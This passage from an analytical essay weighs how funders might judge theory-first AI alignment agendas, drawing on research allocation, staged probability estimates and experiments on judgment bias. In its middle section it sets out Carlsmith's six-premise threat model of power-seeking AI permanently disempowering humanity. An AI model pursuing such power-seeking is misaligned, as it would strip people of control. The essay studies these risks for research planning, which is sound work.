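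The fourth assumption may fail too. Physicists usually assume that some correct theory exists, so a shortage of rivals makes the theory they have more likely to be correct. Alignment, however, may have no solution. If many approaches would work, the problem is probably fairly easy, and the favoured approach is more likely to work. If no other approach would work, the favoured one may well fail too. If the 80% and the 20% in the example are swapped, the same failed search lowers the favoured approach's probability from 50% to 40%. Both effects could be present in alignment, and nobody knows which is larger.

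Cabrera, a philosopher at Kansas State University, argues that Dawid's arguments about string theory are better reasons to pursue a theory than to believe it. The same is true of such arguments for alignment theories. If nobody has another method, a successful Off-Switch proof would be worth more, because an easier method is less likely to make it unnecessary. But a funder who accepts this also has a reason to pay people to look for other methods.

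### Dividing researchers among rivals

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a research community may do worse if everyone joins the most promising approach than if a few people work on something else. The community cares about the chance that somebody succeeds, and an extra person usually raises that chance less by joining a large team than by working on an approach nobody else is pursuing. Researchers can therefore rationally want some colleagues to work on a method that everyone, including those colleagues, considers inferior.

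Suppose ten people working on the favoured approach have a 0.51 chance of success, and nine would have a 0.50 chance. One person working alone on a long shot would have a 0.04 chance. If one of the ten moves to the long shot, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.50 × 0.96, or 0.48. The chance of at least one success therefore rises from 0.51 to 0.52.

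The gain is larger if the long shot succeeds only where the favoured approach fails, because the two chances then add up to 0.54. This could happen if the favoured approach needs neural networks to have tidy internal explanations and the long shot works only if they do not. If the long shot instead succeeds only where the favoured approach does too, the total is 0.50 and the move does harm. A long shot is therefore worth funding if the chance that it succeeds and everything else fails is high enough, which in this example means more than 0.01.

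Individual researchers have little reason to switch to the long shot themselves. Kitcher suggested that ambition could help, because someone who wants a prize may prefer a less crowded field. But ambition isn't enough in this example, because a tenth share of a 0.51 chance is worth 0.051 of the prize, while the long shot is worth only 0.04. A funder or someone else has to make the long shot more attractive.

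The argument assumes that the move lowers the favoured approach's chance of success by 0.01, but no one can estimate an alignment agenda's prospects that precisely. Researchers in a small field are rarely interchangeable. If the person who leaves is hard to replace and the favoured approach falls to 0.48, the combined chance of success is about 0.50 even if the approaches are independent, and no one should have moved. It is also doubtful that they are independent, since rival agendas share a deadline and depend on the same companies to use their results.

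The model also treats the approaches as a fixed list, although researchers often discover a new one while working on an old one. It counts success as all or nothing, and leaves out partial results that two teams could combine. It may also be too permissive, because thousands of ideas have a small chance of succeeding where others fail, and a funder can't give each of them a researcher. The argument shows that a field should not put everyone on one approach, but it gives no reason to choose the Off-Switch Project over another long shot.

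### What current funders ask for

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months. It starred its favourite topics and put a dagger beside those for which it would have a high bar. The starred topics included a fairly theoretical problem, estimating from a model's internals how often it will misbehave in ways too rare for sampling to reveal. The theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly had neither mark. New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI both had daggers. Applicants proposing moonshots also had to explain how their approach would avoid or reduce scheming.

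In the same call, Open Philanthropy wrote that safety far beyond human level seems to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. Its bar for funding such work can still be high, because a field can need a new theory even if most proposals for one are poor. The bar may also reflect how hard such proposals are to judge. Open Philanthropy says that its list is biased towards areas its evaluators know, which is honest but discouraging for anyone with an unfamiliar theory. It also acknowledges that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield useful techniques, but the single projects it expected to fund would typically last six months to two years.

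The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made a much larger grant to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 that plans both experiments and "semiautomated" alignment theory. The grant consists of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest grant yet in technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution promises either progress towards higher-confidence alignment or evidence of why alignment is hard. This resembles the physicists' no-lose argument and has the same weakness as the Off-Switch version, because the work might produce neither. Resolution could meet the conditions on the $52 million by recruiting well and needing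 more computers, so they are not checkpoints.

Coefficient Giving also looks for neglected problems. Its 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which is close to Kitcher's reason for moving people out of a crowded field. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the foundation's early AI safety grants felt highly speculative, and that many of its most important grantees did not look important at first. One was a student side project that received $250,000 in 2019 and grew into MATS, a large training programme. This is some evidence for funding odd proposals. But MATS trains researchers and did not have to prove a theorem, and a few successes do not show how many equally odd grants failed.

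The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, publishes clearer criteria. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to the intended result. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects, and total funding reached £27 million. The number of applications also suggests that the search for alternative approaches had been quite narrow until then.

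These criteria cover much of what the philosophers recommend. Relevance concerns the benefit, feasibility concerns the chance of getting it, and team capability concerns what DiMarco and Khalifa would describe as limits on what scientists can do. Actionability presumably concerns whether anyone could use the result. None of the five directly covers what people would learn from a failed project, although a reviewer could consider that under any of them.

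A more serious difficulty is that reviewers usually score proposals one at a time. Judged alone, the long shot with a 0.04 chance scores lower on feasibility than almost any other proposal, even when adding it would improve the whole set. A moderation board can correct for this if it asks which projects would fail together. UK AISI values breadth, and its grantees include economists who study incentives and physicists who want to make training more predictable. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers work from the most theoretical to the most empirical. But researchers from different disciplines can still rely on the same doubtful assumption about future AI systems, which makes their projects less independent than they look.

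Longview, which runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, asks whether a project has a "legible theory of change". This helps donors spot plans that have no route from theorem to practice, but it also favours agendas whose route is short. The Off-Switch work has a theory of change that could fit in a paragraph. A researcher who is still trying to work out what an agent is would find it much harder to explain theirs, even if their work turned out to matter more.

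The Off-Switch Project would also have trouble with the size and length of these grants. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave each project between £50,000 and £1 million. Five mathematicians on £80,000 a year each would spend the maximum in two and a half years, a quarter of the ten years they want. They would have to ask for money for a first stage and show by the end of it why anyone should pay for the next. They would also need another funder, because UK AISI closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

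## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of conditions

A reviewer who scores a proposal for feasibility has to combine several doubts into one judgement. The reviewer can guess the overall chance of success directly, or make a staged estimate by assigning a probability to each condition and multiplying the probabilities. People who study AI risk have argued for a decade about whether to trust staged estimates.

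### The chain rule

In a hypothetical set of 100 projects like the Off-Switch Project, the mathematicians prove their theorem in 50. In 20 of those 50, the theorem covers the systems that companies build, and in 10 of those 20, the companies use it. So 10 of the 100 projects pass all three steps. Multiplying the fractions that pass each step gives the same answer, because the 50s and 20s cancel: 50/100 × 20/50 × 10/20 = 10/100.

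Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For any conditions A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability. P(B given A) means P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives back P(A and B). Repeating the step extends the rule to C and any number of further conditions. The conditions don't have to be independent, and they can come in any order, provided no step has probability zero.

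Because the rule is exact, it also exposes contradictions. The earlier estimates for the Off-Switch procedure were a 6% chance of adoption overall and a 60% chance given a suitable proof. If companies would never adopt the procedure without such a proof, these figures imply a 10% chance of the proof. If the same person elsewhere gives the proof a 25% chance, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

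People misuse the rule by putting in unconditional probabilities, and also by treating the product as the probability of success. The product is the probability that every condition on the list holds, which equals the probability of success only if success requires all of those conditions and nothing else.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

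Trump won the nomination. A single surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver's figures for the later stages are easier to fault. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A candidate who had passed four stages was stronger than the one Silver had pictured in August, but the last two figures didn't account for that.

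Correcting those two stages would not have made Trump a favourite, because multiplying four 50% chances together and then by 0.75 still gives only about 5%. Most of the doubt was in the early stages, where Silver may have misjudged the candidate. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports Silver's own explanation. FiveThirtyEight had not built a statistical model, because the current nomination process dates only from 1972 and has left little data, and had instead turned "subjective odds" into percentages. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also analyses elections, blames motivated reasoning by people who found Trump disagreeable (*Did data journalism lose*, 2016). On either account, Silver might have said 2% without listing any stages.

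Silver had also begun to abandon the chain before it failed. In early January, before Iowa voted, at least four stages remained. His August figures implied that Trump had at most a 6% chance, but Silver was giving him 12 or 13%. After the race he suggested that 10–12% would have been a sensible starting point. Wang, in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), remarks that this number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and doubts that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

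### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it by splitting an outcome into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. Yudkowsky traces the fallacy to three errors.

One error is failing to condition on the earlier steps. Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule don't change their minds enough when they imagine a surprise. They would revise their estimates much less after imagining a Trump victory in New Hampshire than after seeing one.

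People are also reluctant to assign high probabilities. To match the market in March, a forecaster had to give one of the remaining stages about 90% and the other about 80%. Without a market to cite, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had studied overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% can give a ten-stage outcome at most an 11% chance, however likely it really is. A LessWrong commenter on a set of reviews of a later estimate pointed out that ten superfluous factors, each held to 99% out of modesty, reduce a certainty to about 90%. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

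The remaining error is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Silver's sixth stage never happened, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky doubts this mattered much to the forecast, but says he has often seen the error elsewhere.

The three errors he describes don't justify his conclusion that nobody should reason this way at all. Each is a mistake in choosing the stages or the numbers, and someone who knows about a mistake can try to correct it.

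### Carlsmith's six premises

The largest public trial of the method concerns AI risk itself. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

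1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would gain them: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
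5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and tried to answer it. He warned that he might have treated the premises as less correlated than they are, and he thought a percentage point or two should be added for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. He also recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages had not driven the answer, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

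Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Carlsmith's draft at Open Philanthropy's request. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at each step, so that n steps give about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps then give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. Soares's own figures for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-premise version to check whether the method would pull his own estimate down, and got 69%.

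Soares also gave a reason to expect high probabilities late in a chain. If the world has already passed through two or three surprising stages that somebody named in advance, some underlying force is probably pushing it along, and whoever named the stages probably understood that force.

In his replies in the comments, Carlsmith accepted that last point. He had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may largely be the same worlds. But he held that some outcomes do require many separate things. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, is unlikely however you word it. The skill lies in finding how many separate uncertainties an argument has. When several premises share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. For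 Trump's nomination, the forecaster should have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also did not think he had missed many routes to catastrophe, since nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves most of his premises.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, objected that its six premises lead a reader to ask how likely some particular AI system is to overpower humanity. He thought it more natural to ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which no developer releases such a system. That state is hard to reach when there are many developers, so some premises may deserve very high probabilities that seem overconfident when a reader considers each premise alone. Carlsmith agreed that the state mattered but thought that asking about good outcomes more broadly would bring in unrelated dangers, such as people misusing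 AI systems that work as intended. Lifland's probabilities for the same six premises multiply to 30%.

A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, later gave a 1% probability that all six premises are true. Their figures for the last three were 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, so the product of all six is at most half their direct estimate. A group's combined figures need not multiply exactly, because members disagree about different premises, but a gap this large shows that estimating the whole directly can give a different answer from multiplying the estimates for each premise.

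People who answered the same six questions arrived at 1%, 5%, 30% and 69%, so the number of stages can't have dictated the result. The spread is compatible with Soares's worry, which is about a pull on people who feel unsure. It also suggests that most of the disagreement was about AI, though nobody can yet say which answer was best.

In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so the change doesn't vindicate Soares and Lifland's criticism of the method, though it is in the direction they wanted. Raising the first two premises to certainty and leaving the other four alone would raise the estimate from 5% to about 10%. He could have made most of the change just by expecting capable AI sooner.

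### The defence of staged estimates

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future doctors will revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) answered point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He had set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model, and hoped to reach it, so he was not looking for a low answer. He conceded that it is hard to imagine several successes and fully account for what they would imply, and that an early version had included too many categories of "other" failures, which together came to 75%.

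Kaufman also observes that businesses use staged estimates all the time. A shop that wants to know how many people who see an advertisement will buy something estimates how many will click, how many of those will put an item in the basket, and how many of those will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But the shop has an advantage, because thousands of customers pass through each stage and it can count them. No one can count how many alignment theories hold up when tested on real neural networks. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, someone in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalls that its top forecasters used staged estimates constantly. That is closer to judging a research agenda, but it is one person's memory.

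A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to be sure the errors are gone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The blogger listed five ways to escape this outcome and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, having conditioned explicitly at each stage.

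Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that calling a probability conditional does not make it so. He also thinks the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step is illegitimate once somebody is imagining a specific world in which several things have already gone wrong. He gives an example in which the same reasoning makes extinction look likely. To survive a century with superhuman AI, humanity has to survive every year of it. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, do the same for every other year, and get a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Harms also complained that the chain leaves out some routes to disaster. The blogger separately gave an 8% chance to disaster from people misusing AI, three times the result of the whole five-stage chain.

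Counting alternative routes to success can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a supporter lists six ways the Off-Switch Project might reduce risk and gives each a 30% chance. These chances can't simply be added, since they would total 180%. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. But if all six depend on the theorem being true, and the theorem has a 30% chance of being true, the total cannot exceed 30%. Soares acknowledges that listing routes can inflate an estimate, since giving six alternative routes even odds each brings the probability of any outcome to 63/64. An advocate who replaces a chain of conditions with a list of routes therefore still has to work out which conditions the routes share.

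### Five conditions with a common cause

The Off-Switch Project can succeed only if someone can find the theory it needs, the theory applies to real systems, it arrives in time, developers use it, and no easier method makes it unnecessary. If each of these five conditions has a probability of 0.6 on its own and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

Now suppose the five conditions share a cause. Perhaps neural networks turn out to be simple inside, which would make the theory easier to find and apply, and quicker to finish. Say there is an even chance of this. Each condition has a probability of 0.9 if networks are simple and 0.3 if they are not, and within each case the conditions are independent. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, so someone who estimates them one at a time will notice no difference.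 But the chance that all five hold is now half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.3⁵, or about 0.30.

| Conditions already met | Chance of the next, if independent | Chance that all so far hold | Chance of the next, with the shared cause | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
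| 4 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The probabilities rise because each success is evidence that networks are simple. After four successes, the probability that networks are simple is almost 99%, and the probability of the fifth condition is 0.89. A judge who assigns it 0.6 has made Silver's mistake, though assigning 0.89 on the first day may look reckless to a colleague who has not followed the reasoning.

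The example is generous to the project, because the fifth condition may not become more likely when the others hold. If networks are simple inside, easier methods of controlling them will probably work too, and nobody will need the theorem. Suppose the fifth condition has a probability of 0.3 when networks are simple and 0.9 when they are not. It still averages 0.6, but the chance that all five conditions hold falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the fifth has a probability of only 0.31 once the other four have held. So a judge can't simply raise every later figure to allow for correlation, but has to ask whether each success would make the next condition more or less likely.

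### When the chain leads to success

Silver multiplied probabilities across six stages to estimate the chance of an outcome he doubted, and Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the chance of one he feared. For a theory-first agenda, the same arithmetic estimates the chance of an outcome its researchers are working for. An estimate that is too low makes a danger look remote in Carlsmith's case and a good project look hopeless in this one. Anyone who thinks that staged estimates understate AI risk should therefore suspect that careless ones also understate the prospects of alignment theory.

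That suspicion is reasonable, because the mathematicians choose their steps and try to bring them about. Carlsmith made this point about company chiefs. When one presents a very specific plan, its steps are correlated because the same person foresaw them and can push them through. A team good enough to prove the Off-Switch theorem is more likely than most to notice that the theorem doesn't cover real networks and to fix that. The argument is weaker for conditions the team doesn't control, such as when dangerous AI arrives.

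An estimate is too high if it leaves out a necessary condition. Suppose the five-condition chain gives 0.30, but engineers must also implement the procedure without a serious mistake, which has a probability of 0.8 if the other conditions hold. The estimate falls to 0.24. Leaving out another route to the same goal makes the estimate too low. Suppose an unplanned variant of the theorem would achieve the goal in 5% of the cases where the original chain fails. That adds 0.05 × 0.70 to the original 0.30, for a total of about 0.34. Applicants know their own plan best but may overlook some of its assumptions, while outsiders may not know which steps have substitutes.

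Soares advised Carlsmith to write a chain for the good outcome as well. In his example, which resembles an agenda's list of conditions, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. At probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares did not endorse, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that this result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, and it surely doesn't always, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in 15 years. The same question applies to any agenda's conditions. For example, an applicant who writes that developers "must" adopt a procedure may mean all developers, the leading three or just one.

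The calculation should also include the value of partial success. In the earlier Off-Switch figures, the full goal is worth 100 points, a useful intermediate result 10 and a by-product 1. Suppose finding the theory yields the by-product, and a theory that applies to real systems yields the intermediate result. Counting only what each level adds avoids double counting and gives 1 point for meeting the first condition, 9 more for meeting the first two, and 90 more for meeting all five.

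If the conditions are independent, the expected value is 1 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.36 + 90 × 0.078, or about 10.8 points. With the original shared cause, it is 1 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.45 + 90 × 0.296, or about 31.3. The shared cause makes full success almost four times more likely but raises the expected value less than threefold, because outcomes short of the full goal add more value in the independent case. Those outcomes supply more than a quarter of the expected value when the conditions are independent, and about a twentieth when they share a cause. A funder who hears that an agenda is worth backing for its intermediate results should therefore ask whether those results would arrive even if the main goal failed, or mostly if it succeeded.

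### Making a staged estimate and checking it

The advice of both sides in this dispute fits together into a procedure that a reviewer could finish in an afternoon:

1. Define success precisely, with a date. Write down a direct estimate of its probability before listing any conditions, and decide what probability would justify the grant, as Kaufman did for cryonics.
2. List the conditions. For each, try to describe a success without it. If that is easy, it isn't a condition, and the estimate has to allow for the other route. Merge conditions that nearly always hold together, and split any that hide two separate doubts.
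3. Look for causes that affect several conditions, such as the speed of AI progress or the skill of the team. Make a separate estimate with the most important cause present and another with it absent, then average them according to how likely the cause is.
4. Go through the conditions in order. Before giving each number, write a sentence about what the earlier successes would have taught an observer. Use 95% or 99% where the sentence supports it, and 10% where it supports that.
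5. Add the chance that success comes by a route outside the list, counting only the worlds where the listed conditions do not all hold. Then add the partial payoffs.
6. Repeat the estimate with about half as many conditions, and again with the conditions in a different order. Write a chain for failure too. The probabilities of success and failure should add up to 1.
7. Vary the doubtful figures and report the range. Carlsmith's low and high figures for his premises gave anything from 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

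The staged estimate will rarely match the direct one. Suppose a reviewer's direct estimate for the Off-Switch Project was 20% and the chain gives 8%. Averaging the two would hide the reason for the gap. The reviewer should ask how likely the fifth condition would be if the other four had already come true. If the answer is 0.9 and the chain uses 0.6, the chain's estimate is too low. If the reviewer realises that the 20% was the chance of proving the theorem and didn't account for whether anyone would use it, the direct estimate is too high.

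Sometimes the gap remains after all of this because the reviewer has a hunch about the team that doesn't belong to any one condition. Whether the gap matters then depends on the threshold from the first step. If the grant is worth making at 5%, the reviewer can recommend it without choosing between 8% and 20%. If it is worth making only at 15% or higher, the reviewer should tell the funder that the recommendation depends on the hunch.

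## Experiments on judging chains and proposals

A reviewer might directly estimate 20% for the Off-Switch Project but get 8% from a chain. It would then help to know which kind of estimate is usually wrong, and whether it tends to be too high or too low. Psychologists have studied parts of this question since the 1970s, mostly with gambles, medical cases and student coursework. Other researchers have followed real proposals to see whether the ones reviewers liked turned out well.

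### Bets on chains of events

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested how people judge a series of events. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of them. Two other psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the gambles, all with coloured marbles:

- Draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The chance of winning is 50%.
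- Draw a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90% are red. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Most people preferred betting on seven wins in a row, at 90% each, to betting on the single draw. They also preferred the single draw to at least one win in seven, at 10% each, so they chose the worse gamble both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the probability of each draw and don't adjust far enough from it. As a result, a plan that needs every step to work looks safer than it is, and so does a machine that fails if any one part fails.

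The same error would make a direct estimate for the Off-Switch Project too high. If the proof needs seven lemmas and each has a 90% chance of holding, a reviewer may feel that the proof is very likely to succeed, when its chance is about 48%. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this error, so the bets support estimating in stages rather than by hunch. But the bettors knew what was in the bags, and the draws were independent. A reviewer has to invent a conditional probability for every step, and the bets can't show how often people who do this commit the multiple-stage fallacy. The bets also don't show how large the error is, since someone who takes the 48% gamble over the 50% one may have overestimated its chance by only three points.

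Adding a step to a scenario can make it seem more likely. This breaks the conjunction rule, by which two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters at a 1982 conference followed the rule. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events together.

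The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. A proposal can likewise make an outcome seem more likely by giving a reason for it. "Companies will adopt our procedure because regulators will demand it" sounds more likely than "companies will adopt our procedure", although it claims more. Detail is sometimes evidence that a team has thought ahead, as Carlsmith argued about company chiefs. But a reviewer who likes the story about regulators should also ask how likely adoption is if regulators don't demand it.

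### Listing the possibilities

Experiments on "unpacking", which critics of staged estimates sometimes cite, found that listing the parts of an event changes how probable it seems. The parts are mostly alternatives, any one of which would be enough for the event to happen, rather than stages that must all happen. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event usually seems more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description lists what could happen instead.

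Doctors also give a set of possibilities more probability when some of them are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the doctors with the short list and 16% from the others.

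The long list may have helped some doctors by reminding them of appendicitis, but forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the results of a study in Tel Aviv. There, 52 experienced doctors read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, leave but die within a year, live for one to ten years, or live for longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which total 164% rather than 100%. All four were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

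The surplus disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying during it, a total of 99%. These estimates were consistent with each other, but both could still have been wrong.

If a funder asks four specialists to each judge how likely the Off-Switch Project is to fail in a different way, and adds up their answers, the project may look hopeless even though no one has learned anything new about it. The same effect helps the mathematicians when they list six routes to success. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so a reviewer who splits failure into five kinds should split success as well. Listing more possibilities can also affect what people do. When the researchers described a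 patient with fever and a headache and mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of students wanted a brain scan. When they also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

But in six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), listing the parts of an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of those parts anyway. A long description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A list of obvious ways a project could fail might therefore make an experienced reviewer more confident in it but alarm a newcomer.

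None of these experiments tests the multiple-stage fallacy itself. To test it, researchers would have to ask people for the conditional probabilities of the stages in many real cases, multiply them, and compare the results with direct guesses and with what happened. In the nearest work, from 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several factors and multiplying them. Multiplying helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the answers worse.

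Multiplying works well when the errors in the factors cancel, as when someone guesses one factor too high and another too low. The errors can't cancel if caution pushes every factor down, as Soares suspected it did for Carlsmith's premises. MacGregor and Armstrong's result gives some support to estimating an agenda's chances in stages when nobody has a good sense of the overall chances, but less if the reviewer knows as little about the steps as about the whole.

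### When the work will be finished

A theory-first agenda has to deliver in time, and its timetable usually comes from the people seeking funding. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would submit their theses. The 33 who submitted within the next two semesters had expected to take 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as possible.

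In a later study, students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as students who did not, so the optimism was not merely politeness to the interviewer. The students said they were 74% certain of finishing a piece of coursework on time, but they finished 37% of the pieces on time.

To find out why, the researchers had another group think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for doing the work and only 3% were about what might go wrong. Another 7% were about past experiences, mostly successes.

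Reminding students of their record did not help much. Some students acknowledged that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but still predicted that they would finish their next assignment earlier than they did. The optimism disappeared only when the researchers also made students connect their past difficulties with the new task. Even then, the typical error was as large as before, and some predictions were now too late instead of too early.

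Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take. The researchers told 123 other students the deadline for someone's assignment and that person's own prediction, along with the person's plans, past record or both. The people doing the work had expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers thought about past performance and possible problems far more often than the people doing the work did, but their predictions were no more accurate.

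A funder who doubles every timetable might therefore get the average right and still be wrong about most teams. But in the thesis study, students who predicted longer times generally took longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is no such relationship. So if the Off-Switch team expects to take three years and another team expects to take eight, the Off-Switch team will probably finish sooner, even if both are late.

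Deadlines also affected when students finished their work. Those with coursework due in about 13 days expected to finish it in 6 but took 11. Four fifths met the deadline, which predicted when they would finish much better than their own estimates did. A funder's checkpoint might similarly get researchers to write a paper by December, but it can't make them discover a theorem by then.

The main reason for caution in applying the studies to theory is that the Off-Switch theorem may be false, whereas a student who keeps working on a thesis will almost always finish it. The average of 55.5 days leaves out the four students who had still not submitted after two semesters. Omitting them makes a modest difference, but an average that left out every unfinished proof could be very misleading.

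### What reviewers' scores predict

Funders ask other scientists to review proposals and rarely rely on applicants' own forecasts. The largest body of evidence on whether such review works comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The NIH converts reviewers' scores into percentiles, where lower is better.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the later output of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. Grants with scores worse by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between scores, produced about 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

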